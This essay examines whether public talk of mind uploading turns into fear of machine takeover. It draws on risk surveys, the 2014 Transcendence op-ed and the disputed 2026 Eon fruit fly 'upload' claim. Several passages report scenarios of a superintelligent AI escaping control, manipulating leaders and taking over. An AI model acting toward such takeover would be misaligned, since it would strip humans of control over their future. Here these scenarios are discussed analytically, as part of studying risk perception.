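# Popular and Expert Views of Existential Risk in Public Discussion of Mind Uploading and Machine Minds

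## What mind uploading, machine minds and existential risk mean

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind into a computer. Nobody has done it to a human or any other mammal. The mind that would result is called an upload. A machine mind is any mind running on a computer, whether it comes from a brain or was designed, and it may or may not be conscious. Public discussion of uploading and machine minds has a reputation for turning to the fear that machines will harm or replace humanity. It is hard to judge whether this reputation is deserved when people use the same few words for several technologies and several dangers.

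### Copying a brain and designing a machine

The most developed proposal for uploading is whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Most later writers follow the account that Sandberg and Bostrom gave in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) after a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers in Oxford.

Uploading has three steps. Technicians first scan the brain, which in practice means fixing it chemically, cutting it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and imaging every section with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain. Software then turns the images into a model. It traces each neuron from section to section and finds the synapses where neurons meet, producing a map of neurons and their connections called a connectome. Engineers must also estimate how each neuron and connection behaves.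 Finally, a computer runs the model, connected to a simulated or robotic body through which it can sense and move.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of intelligence. A list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another would be enough, so a team might build a working emulation without knowing how it produces thought or consciousness. They also describe several levels of success. An emulation whose activity resembles one particular brain more than any other is at a fairly high level. The levels above that are an emulation with conscious experience and one that really is the same person continuing, but they leave both aside as philosophical. Most people who talk about uploading themselves have the highest level in mind. Some sceptics doubt that even the lower levels are possible. An article in The Conversation reports the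 objections that a brain works as it does only in a body, and that a mind may be more than what a brain does.

Research is still far from uploading a human mind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found complete connectomes, or neural wiring maps, at the level of single synapses only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest reconstructed piece of human brain was about a cubic millimetre. A wiring map alone also does not show how the cells behave, and no team had yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

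Designed AI is artificial intelligence that engineers build or train without copying a particular brain. A language model trained on someone's diary might write very much like that person, but Zanichelli and colleagues call such a model a simulation because it reproduces the person's outputs without the brain processes that cause them. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), a reply to a viral claim from that spring, similarly argues that engineers judge an AI system by how well it does a task but should judge an emulation by how closely its inner activity matches the brain's.

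Any argument about the danger of a machine mind depends on whether it is an upload or a designed AI. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulation would inherit the traits of the person it came from and then change with its own experience. On that assumption, one could guess what an upload might do from what the person was like and what has happened to the copy since. A designed AI has no such original, and the worry is about what goals its training produced.

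### Four dangers

Some fears concern harm to the uploaded person. Somebody could torture, hack, own or switch off an upload, or the upload might be only a copy and the original person dead. These fears can be intense without implying any risk to humanity as a whole.

Harm done by uploads or their owners is a separate concern. An upload would be a human mind with new powers, especially speed and the ability to copy itself, and whoever controlled many copies would have those powers too. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge touched on this in 1993 while writing about people who enhance their intelligence with machines. He thought a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

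In the familiar story of harm from designed AI, engineers build a system more capable than themselves and cannot stop it from taking over. AI safety specialists count people using AI to seize power over others as a separate risk. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a poll from February 2026, 43 of 59 respondents wanted their field to put more effort into the risk of takeover by humans using AI. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on the risk of takeover by AI itself.

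Humanity could also be replaced gradually, without any attack. Machines might outcompete people for land, energy and income until few humans could afford to live, or people might voluntarily hand over control to successors. People disagree about whether a voluntary handover would be a disaster. One respondent to the safety leaders' survey did not count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately empowered a successor species that kept many human values. In the comments below the survey, a reader quotes a definition of extinction by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt under which people who consented to uploading do not count as dead. Someone who thinks an upload is only a copy would describe the same future as the death of everyone. What counts as an existential risk therefore depends partly on whether an upload is the same person as the original.

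Public discussion, and research on it, often doesn't distinguish between these dangers. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked people to rank a list of worries about uploading that included torture, hacking and ownership of one's mind alongside the preservation of evil minds and the impact on humanity as a species.

### Extinction, catastrophe, disempowerment

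An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. Surveys seldom use that wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) polled 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked about extinction or severe disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts about catastrophe, but with very different thresholds.

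| Survey | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5% |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median expert 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
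| Saeri and colleagues | Harm from dangerous AI capabilities reaches, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025 to 2030 | Mean 21.5% with no new safeguards |

The entries in the last column measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, and their deaths would still leave over seven billion alive. A million deaths is roughly one person in 8,000, and an AI failure that killed no one could reach the same category through financial loss alone. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting contest, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, which the contest's organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left.

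When a question combines extinction with disempowerment, the answers don't show which of the two people fear. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future need not be bad. The word "doom" is also ambiguous, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that it may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on who is speaking.

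Survey answers are also logically inconsistent. In the 2023 survey, some AI researchers estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Others estimated the probability that AI advances would cause either outcome for any reason. The first probability should be no higher than the second, because the broader question includes every case covered by the narrower one. Yet the median was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one, probably because mentioning loss of control made one route to disaster easier to picture.

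Surveys can also measure concern about AI without asking for a probability. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that the "extinction or disempowerment" wording treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risk. In a 2024 survey, they asked AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3% named an existential risk. This is compatible with the median of 5%, because the 3% is the share of researchers who put extinction first, while the 5% is the chance a typical researcher assigns to it. A researcher could think AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation as their main worry.

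### Framing

A frame is the choice of content and wording that makes some aspects of a subject stand out in a message. In emphasis framing, communicators stress different aspects of the same subject. For example, one article about AI may focus on the risk of extinction and another on the risk of lost jobs. Both may be accurate, but they give readers different information.

Equivalence framing presents the same information in different forms, such as a 5% chance of extinction and a 1-in-20 chance. A perfectly consistent person would react to both alike, but people are not that consistent about small probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors* cites work by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came when people saw example odds of rare events.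 Those examples added information, so this is not a pure case of equivalence framing, but it is a reason not to take any single public estimate literally. Commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought experts were less susceptible to the effect because most of them already had views on the subject.

### How uploading and takeover came to share an audience

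Mind uploading and machine minds have long been discussed together. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described the transfer of a human mind into a machine and also presented intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, cited the book on the growth of computing power and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, after which "the human era will be ended". He called that point the "Singularity", beyond which existing ways of predicting the future would fail. He raised physical extinction as one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest, but he also dwelt on immortality, on humans becoming their own successors, and on what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged".

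Seven years later Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, brought the matter to a mass readership in a *Wired* cover story, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. According to the commentary *Joy to the World*, Joy became alarmed after reading a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with machines or download their consciousness into them. Joy did not explore that scenario in depth. He took up Moravec's idea that robots would outcompete people for resources, as placental mammals in the Americas had wiped out competing marsupials. By this account, one of the best-known warnings about machines began with uploading but moved away from it almost at once. A New Jersey newspaper went further that October, when Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, introduced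 Joy's warning under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?"

Among enthusiasts, the overlap arose partly because the same people were reading the same things. In *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, Smith (2000) expressed surprise that nobody there had yet reacted to Joy. The list was a forum for people who hoped technology would lengthen and enlarge human life. The economist Robin Hanson took part in an online debate on Vinge's singularity, wrote about the economics of copyable brains, and attended the Oxford workshop on emulation.

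### Who counts as an expert

The "experts" in this field include at least four groups with different knowledge. Neuroscientists can judge whether emulation is feasible and what stands in its way, but few work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to its direct objectives. The technical literature barely covers danger, and the omission is deliberate. The Zanichelli report leaves out ethics and consciousness, and the Oxford workshop set aside social consequences.

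Knowing how current AI systems work does not make researchers good at predicting the fate of humanity, and *Thousands of AI Authors* acknowledges that its respondents have no known forecasting skill. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

AI safety specialists know the arguments, but they tend to enter the field because those arguments persuaded them. The organisers of the safety leaders' survey acknowledge this about their own sample, and one critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. This kind of selection can outweigh every other influence on a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) asked an audience that had chosen to attend a slightly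 altered version of the AI researchers' question, and the median answer before the event was around 50%.

Forecasters include superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They usually know less about AI than specialists do, and their record comes from questions that resolve within a few years, not a century. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants in which the concerned domain experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups disagree mostly about the most extreme outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters' median chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050 was 70%, above the experts' 62%.

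### The claim to test

The claim is that public discussion of uploading and machine minds shifts to fear that machines will harm humanity. Someone who hears about uploading and responds with fears of killer robots is an example of this shift, but someone who worries that a company might torture her copy is not. Telling these cases apart requires knowing both what people feared and what they were responding to.

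Reader comments and public episodes show what people raise unprompted, but only among those who choose to write. Studies of fiction and news show which dangers audiences encounter. Surveys reach people who never comment, but they present respondents with the researchers' own list of worries. Only experiments can show whether a particular presentation changes what people believe. Nearly all of this evidence concerns designed AI. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in a single survey. In 2024, Thornton and colleagues reviewed research on public attitudes to mind uploading and counted two published studies.

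## Two public episodes: a 2014 film and a 2026 fruit fly video

The film *Transcendence* (2014) and a video of a simulated fruit fly (2026) both brought mind uploading to a large audience. In 2014 the conversation quickly moved to the dangers of designed AI, in large part because of scientists. In 2026 it mostly stayed on copied minds. Two episodes can show that such a shift happens and who brings it about, but not how often it happens, because a Hollywood release and a viral video are unusual events. Only systematic counts of articles and comments could establish what is typical.

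### A film about an upload, an op-ed about AI

In *Transcendence*, anti-technology extremists fatally wound Will Caster, an AI researcher played by Johnny Depp. His wife and a friend copy his mind into a computer before he dies. Once online, the upload makes a fortune and develops machines that can both heal and control people. The other characters disagree about whether it is still Caster and whether they should destroy it. Neuroscience Of, a popular science website, lists the film and Amazon's series *Upload* among stories inspired by the idea of a digital afterlife.

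The film was frightening before any scientist commented on it. The danger it depicts is harm done by an upload, and much of the suspense comes from not knowing whether the copy has kept the man's values.

As the film opened in April 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published the op-ed *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) in the Huffington Post. The Independent ran a lightly edited version on 1 May as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Both versions open with the film. The scientists write that it might tempt people to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so could be the worst mistake humanity ever makes.

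Hawking and his co-authors then note that militaries are considering weapons that choose their own targets. After that, they say, AI may bring both great wealth and great economic disruption. In the long run, they see no physical law that prevents a machine from computing better than a human brain, and a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. They credit this last idea to the mathematician Irving Good, who described it in 1965, and connect it with Vinge's singularity. Such a machine might outwit financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that humans can't understand. They argue that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They also say that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty.

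The scientists never mention uploading or emulation, and they refer to human brains only as a standard that machines could surpass. They mention the film once more, to say that an explosive transition might play out differently from the one on screen and that Depp's character calls it "transcendence". The op-ed does not tell readers that this character is a copy of a man.

The omission is partly defensible because Good's argument concerns self-improvement, and an upload able to redesign itself might set off the same process as a designed AI. But controlling an upload is a different problem from controlling a designed AI, because only an upload has an original. Caster's wife and friends know what he used to want, so they can look for signs that the upload has changed. The film's plot is about this problem, but the op-ed, which relies on the film's fame, leaves it out.

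The scientists also had reasons to write about AI apart from the film. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes did serious research on the risks, and named four such institutes. One was the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as its advisers when it publicised the op-ed in *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*. They already had a warning to give and the film gave them an occasion, so it would be a stretch to say that thinking about uploading had made them afraid of machines.

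Editors and reporters moved further from the film's story of an uploaded husband. The Independent's headline quoted Hawking as saying that *Transcendence* looks at the implications of AI, but the sentence isn't in the article. Rougeau, in *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* at the technology site TechRadar, described Depp's character as "a rogue artificial intelligence". Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* does identify the character as a researcher, but its writer had not seen the film and relied on a critic who associated it with a "culture of technophobia". Wei's blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted the op-ed under a title that names the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

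The op-ed warned about designed AI and left out uploading, but some readers brought it back. In a discussion on the Civilization Fanatics forum, one poster predicted that people would upload their consciousness long before anyone built a truly sapient AI. Another replied that computing power alone would not be enough, since a personality depends on very fine details of neural structure. A third poster, tired of hearing about extinction, called AI "our children".

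### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

Eon Systems is a San Francisco startup that wants to emulate whole brains, eventually human ones. In early March 2026 its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video on X. On the left, a virtual fly walks across sand, stops to groom itself and eats a piece of banana. On the right, a cloud of flickering dots forms the shape of a fly's brain.

Wissner-Gross called this the first "multi-behavior brain upload". *The First whole-brain emulation* (Clark, 2026), a message to an online discussion group, quotes a passage in which he said viewers were seeing a copy of a biological brain "making a body move", not an animation or a program that had learned to imitate a fly through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In an extract in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, he attributes the fly's behaviour to the emulated brain's own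 circuits.

The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, followed on 8 March with *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain what the 91% measured. He acknowledged that his team could not trace the neurons that drive the fly's muscles, because nobody had scanned its body, and that the model could not form long-term memories. He also said that nobody knew what the simulated fly experienced, if anything, and that Eon was working to give it a rich environment in case it had experiences.

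In the same thread, Andregg himself brought up superintelligent AI. He wrote that, as things stood, a few laboratories would build opaque systems and everyone else would have to hope that these were aligned with human values. An upload, he argued, would keep a person's values and run fast enough to keep up with AI. He was offering uploading as protection against designed AI, whereas in 2014 scientists had used a story about an upload to warn people about AI. He ended by inviting readers to help his company build uploads.

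The posts drew millions of views. On 10 March, Al Bawaba's *'Humans are next'* (2026) reported that concerns had flooded social media. The headline refers to Eon's plan to attempt mouse and human brains after the fly, though it sounds like a threat. The article also misreported Wissner-Gross as saying that the video showed a reinforcement learning policy, which he had denied. The full headline of *Scientists just uploaded a fly’s brain into a computer*, from the entertainment site We Got This Covered, calls the fly "yet another manmade horror". The piece also relayed the doubts of a YouTube commenter, who had noticed that the fly's eating looked like a looped animation. The Decoder's headline, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, at least attributed the claim to the company.

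### What the demonstration did

Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), on the same day as Al Bawaba's story. The account describes a work in progress that combines models other researchers had already published.

The main brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu, who works at Eon, and his collaborators. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a connectome of an adult fly. Every neuron follows a simple rule called leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total, which decays over time, passes a threshold. For the body, Eon used NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that moves in a physics simulator.

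The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust lands on the fly, for example, the program activates the touch neurons in its antennae. The activity spreads through the connectome and may reach descending neurons, which in a living fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's software reads a few of these neurons and converts their activity into an instruction such as "groom" or "turn left". The body carries out the instruction, and its movement changes what the fly senses in the next exchange.

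Most of what viewers admire in the video is the fly's walk, which the connectome did not produce. Controllers in the body model, which their developers had trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. In a real fly, over 1,000 descending neurons send commands to the nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn them into coordinated movements of six legs. Eon read only a handful of the descending neurons and left out the nerve cord. Its team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron would affect, for example, turning speed. They compare their method, fairly, to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

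*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks after the video, suggests that the brain model did not need to contribute much. The video would look much the same if someone replaced the connectome with a short script that makes the fly groom when there is dust, feed when there is sugar and otherwise walk forward. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of very similar behaviour with no connectome involved. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, calls this a "puppet effect" and argues that even a random signal could look like fly behaviour once it had passed through such a body.

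The flickering brain on the right of the screen was misleading in another way, because viewers would naturally assume that its activity was causing the movement on the left. Carboncopies traces the displayed activity to a second model, built by Lappalainen and colleagues, of the fly's visual system. They trained a network on a visual task, using a circuit template drawn from many repeats of the same circuit, so the model does not describe how one particular fly's brain works. Eon fed this model's output into the main one but concedes that the visual activity was "decorative", because it hardly affected what the fly did.

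Shiu's model is still a real scientific result. It uses little more than the wiring to predict which neurons respond to a taste or a touch, and it did select among behaviours in the demonstration. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* grants that neuroscientists would not have objected if Eon had announced the first closed loop between a connectome-based brain model and a body model.

The corrections reached fewer people than the claim. The same essay guesses that a few hundred neuroscientists would have read a careful technical post, compared with the millions who saw the announcement. One commenter below the essay had read the post and still not realised that the brain wasn't controlling the fly's legs. Eon's technical account doesn't contain the 91% figure or describe any test that could have produced it. Yet Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) still repeated the number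 on 6 December, nine months later, although it did say that the fly cannot remember anything.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded to Eon with an experiment testing whether a brain model from the wrong animal could also make a virtual fly walk. Her team had started it the previous December and hurried to finish after the video came out, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

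*The digital sphinx* (2026), published in the journal eLife, attached the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, to a simulated fly body. Signals from the fly's joints went to the worm's sensory neurons at random. An artificial neural network connected the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, and was trained by reinforcement learning until the legs moved like those of real flies. The worm's own wiring was left unchanged.

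The fly walked very realistically, but the worm's connectome can hardly have contained the instructions for walking. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The trained network had learned those instructions, so a lifelike walk is poor evidence that the brain model behind it is accurate.

It is less certain how far this counts against Eon. The company says it chose the links between brain and body by hand and used leg controllers trained beforehand. But The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect the pieces, which would make its fly more like Brunton's. Srinivas Turaga, who studies connectomes at the Janelia Research Campus, told the magazine that Eon had not published enough for anyone to know whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

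eLife's reviewers had the same difficulty. One wrote that Brunton's team had to build a refutation "against an undefined target". The reviewers supported the warning but wanted better evidence for it. Brunton's team asserted that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's brain, for instance, and had not tried one. Two reviewers pointed out that a worm's nervous system produces rhythms for crawling, so the trained network may have been exploiting a biologically real rhythm. If so, the trick might not work for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as finding the way by sight. Another good question was how the team would have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. A researcher who puts a fly's brain in a fly's body has no such warning.

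Eon conceded some of the criticism. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He said part of the company's aim had been to show that the work was exciting and no longer science fiction. Andregg defended the original word. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes him telling The Verge that he didn't think of uploading "as a binary concept" and that there were different levels of it.

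He has a precedent in Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success. But their higher levels require a model to resemble one particular brain, and Eon offered no evidence that its fly resembles the individual whose brain supplied the wiring. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* adds that if a model this loose counts as a partial upload, so does every computer model that uses anatomical wiring, including Shiu's 2024 model before Eon gave it a body.

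Some of the criticism came from people close to the company. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had privately advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hayworth later accused the company of trying to steal a victory that belonged to future scientists. Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted Hayworth's first comment. Anders Sandberg, also an adviser, was friendlier and looked forward to learning what worked and what didn't.

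These specialists argued about whether the claim about the fly was true, and none of them warned of danger to humanity. When Carboncopies wrote about risk, it meant that the field could lose funding and public trust, much as the 1989 announcement of cold fusion had embarrassed nuclear physics. In 2014, by contrast, the scientists who commented on an uploading story turned it into a warning about AI.

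### What the fly made people afraid of

News outlets quoted only a few members of the public, and presumably chose the more striking remarks. Al Bawaba quoted one X user who wrote that consciousness is software and that someone had just proved "it can be copy-pasted", and another who found the fly creepy because "this isn't AI" and the animal simply lived on its own. Both were reacting to the idea of copied life, and neither mentioned an attack on people. If these remarks fit any of the four dangers, it is harm to the uploaded person, though neither user named a harm.

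Al Bawaba also reported that many users compared the news to a dystopian science fiction film, and We Got This Covered found people comparing it to the television series *Black Mirror*. Such comparisons are hard to classify because *Black Mirror* has episodes about tormented digital copies of people and one about killer robots, and a one-line post seldom makes clear which its author means. Another user asked why nobody was "freaking out", but didn't say what about. The site's own writer pointed out that an uploaded human would be a copy, with the original still stuck in a body.

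Others worried about the fly. On a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, Braathen asked whether a fly that exists only in a computer deserves moral consideration, and thought that in theory it should feel pleasure and pain. Braathen was partly hopeful, because millions of simulated flies might live in ideal conditions and simulations might spare living flies in laboratories. Andregg's promise of a rich environment also concerns the fly's welfare.

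None of these reactions clearly expressed a fear of machine rule. RoboHorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026), from a small robotics site, describes the demonstration as "digital necromancy", which suggests raising the dead more than a machine uprising. Andregg himself connected the fly with dangerous AI, and his talk of humans keeping up with superintelligence also touches on gradual replacement. Mindplex reports that the podcaster Matthew Berman went from the fly to the theory that everyone is already living in a simulation.

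Nobody quoted in these reports feared an upload gaining enormous power over other people, as happens in *Transcendence*. The choice of animal may explain this. A fly that can walk, groom and eat doesn't threaten anyone. An equally convincing video of an uploaded person might have produced very different comments.

A second wave of interest in digital flies came in September, when the Janelia Research Campus and Google Research released a connectome of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, containing more than 166,000 neurons. Ferreira (2026), in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*, reported that a graduate student, Evan Sinclair Smith, had used the connectome to move a fly around Minecraft by 4 September, and that his post drew millions of views within a day. Other people had the fly play Doom, trade bitcoin, cut doner kebab and write LinkedIn posts, and somebody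 built it a virtual heaven to retire to. The debates that Ferreira mentions, on Reddit and elsewhere, were about whether it was ethical to use a fly's brain like this.

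## What fiction, news and reader comments say

Researchers have collected a good deal of data on public discussion of designed AI, including which risks newspapers report and what readers write in the comments. Machine revolt is a staple of fiction but a small part of the news, though it was the most common theme in one small sample of comments. Nobody seems to have counted how often talk of uploading turns into fear of machines.

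### How a content analysis works

Content analysis turns a collection of texts into numbers that other people can check. Researchers first choose the texts by setting the outlets, dates and search terms. This choice can determine the result in advance. For example, if researchers collect only articles containing both "AI" and "extinction", every article in the sample will mention extinction, so they can't use it to measure how often articles about AI do.

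The researchers then define their categories in a codebook, with examples of what belongs in each. A category called "fear of machines" would be nearly useless for judging the claim about uploading, because it would include both a comment about Skynet and a comment about a company torturing an upload. Coders read each text and assign it to one or more categories. At least two coders should code the same sample independently, to check that they interpret the definitions the same way.

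Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 5% of articles, at random, as mentioning extinction. They will agree on 90.5% of the articles, almost always because neither marked the article. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It equals one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement scores 1 and random coding scores about 0. If the coders still marked 5% of articles each but agreed on 95% of them, they would score only 0.47, because their 5% disagreement is more than half of the 9.5% expected by chance.

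Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, applied the method to English-language news that appeared in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They tried to download about 163,000 articles but obtained only 42,853, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks and summarised what each reported. Two of the researchers then coded 1,060 of these summaries by hand, with an alpha of 0.97. Their starting list of categories, which came from government and company policies on AI, did not include existential risk, so they added it.

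GPT-4o coded the remaining summaries and was much less reliable than the two human coders. Measured against their coding, it scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of true cases it found with the share of its finds that were correct. About 15% of its answers were plainly wrong rather than debatable. The researchers therefore reported only six broad categories, including existential risk, in which it had found at least 70% of the cases the humans found. Because GPT-4o did most of the coding, the near-perfect agreement between the two humans is little evidence that the final counts are accurate.

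### Living forever and being overthrown

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear. Which of the two comes true depends on whether people stay in control. The hope of immortality goes with the fear of inhumanity, the loss of one's identity. Ease, or a life free of work, goes with obsolescence. Gratification, in which machines satisfy every desire, goes with alienation, in which people no longer need each other. Dominance, or power over others, goes with uprising, in which AI turns against the people who built it.

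In Cave and Dihal's scheme, uploading and machine revolt belong to different pairs of hope and fear. Uploading promises immortality, and the matching fear is that whoever lives forever will no longer be the same person, or a person at all. The fear of revolt grows out of the wish for power. Someone who responds to uploading by talking about an uprising has therefore switched from one pair to the other. But the scheme lists themes without measuring how common each one is, and a single work can combine two pairs. In *Transcendence*, for example, a dying man's upload begins to control people.

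Fiction about uploading mostly stays with the first pair, at least in the books Cave (2020) discusses in *AI: Artificial Immortality and Narratives of Mind Uploading*. He compares nonfiction by Moravec and Kurzweil with fiction by writers such as William Gibson, Greg Egan and Pat Cadigan. The technologists promise that uploading will fulfil every wish, and they assume that technology will keep improving exponentially and that the person will survive the transfer. The novelists question all this. Cave groups their doubts under identity, stability and substrate, which roughly cover whether the upload is the same person, whether it would stay that way, and what it needs to keep running. These are mainly dangers to the uploaded person, although an unstable upload with great power could threaten everyone else too. Stories about these dangers don't necessarily put audiences off, since survey researchers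 have found that watching science fiction predicts support for uploading.

Stories about designed AI more often end in revolt. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, traces the machine uprising from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", to the *Terminator* films and *The Matrix*. He considers it the typical plot for stories in which AI begins to surpass human intelligence. He chose famous works and mentions exceptions such as *Wall-E*, so his history doesn't measure how common the plot is either. He also notes that journalists mention Skynet both to raise alarm and to mock people who are alarmed, so a computer search for the word wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of article.

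Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further and argues that the idea of AI as an existential risk began in fiction. Fiction certainly supplied the imagery, but the 2014 op-ed's argument about a machine that redesigns itself came from a mathematician. Even an idea that began in a novel could be true.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people from a panel chosen to represent the UK population to learn how familiar these stories are. Respondents read a sentence about each of the eight hopes and fears, in random order. They said whether they had heard the idea before, then rated how they felt about it, from concerned to excited, and how likely it was to come true.

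| Hope or fear | What respondents read, in brief | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | AI transforms medicine so that people can live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | AI enhances bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers do more everyday tasks | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
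| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |

More than three times as many people recognised uprising as recognised inhumanity. That familiarity might explain why someone with little to say about uploading would bring up a robot revolt. But the survey can't confirm this because it didn't include uploading. It described immortality as a result of medicine and inhumanity as a result of enhanced bodies. Its sentence on uprising was also mild, describing computers becoming more powerful than people, which could happen without an attack. Obsolescence, which is mainly about work, was better known and more worrying than uprising.

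Before showing people these sentences, Cave and colleagues asked them to describe AI to a friend in their own words. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots and 7.7% expressed anxiety, some with a single word such as "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction, of whom six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, about a robot child, and two named *The Terminator*. These answers give little direct support to the view that Hollywood dictates what the public thinks, though people may absorb ideas from films without naming them.

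### How much of the news is about extinction

Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many computer scientists and technologists privately complain that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Such articles exist, some with a picture of a Terminator at the top, but judging by the counts, they seem to be a small minority.

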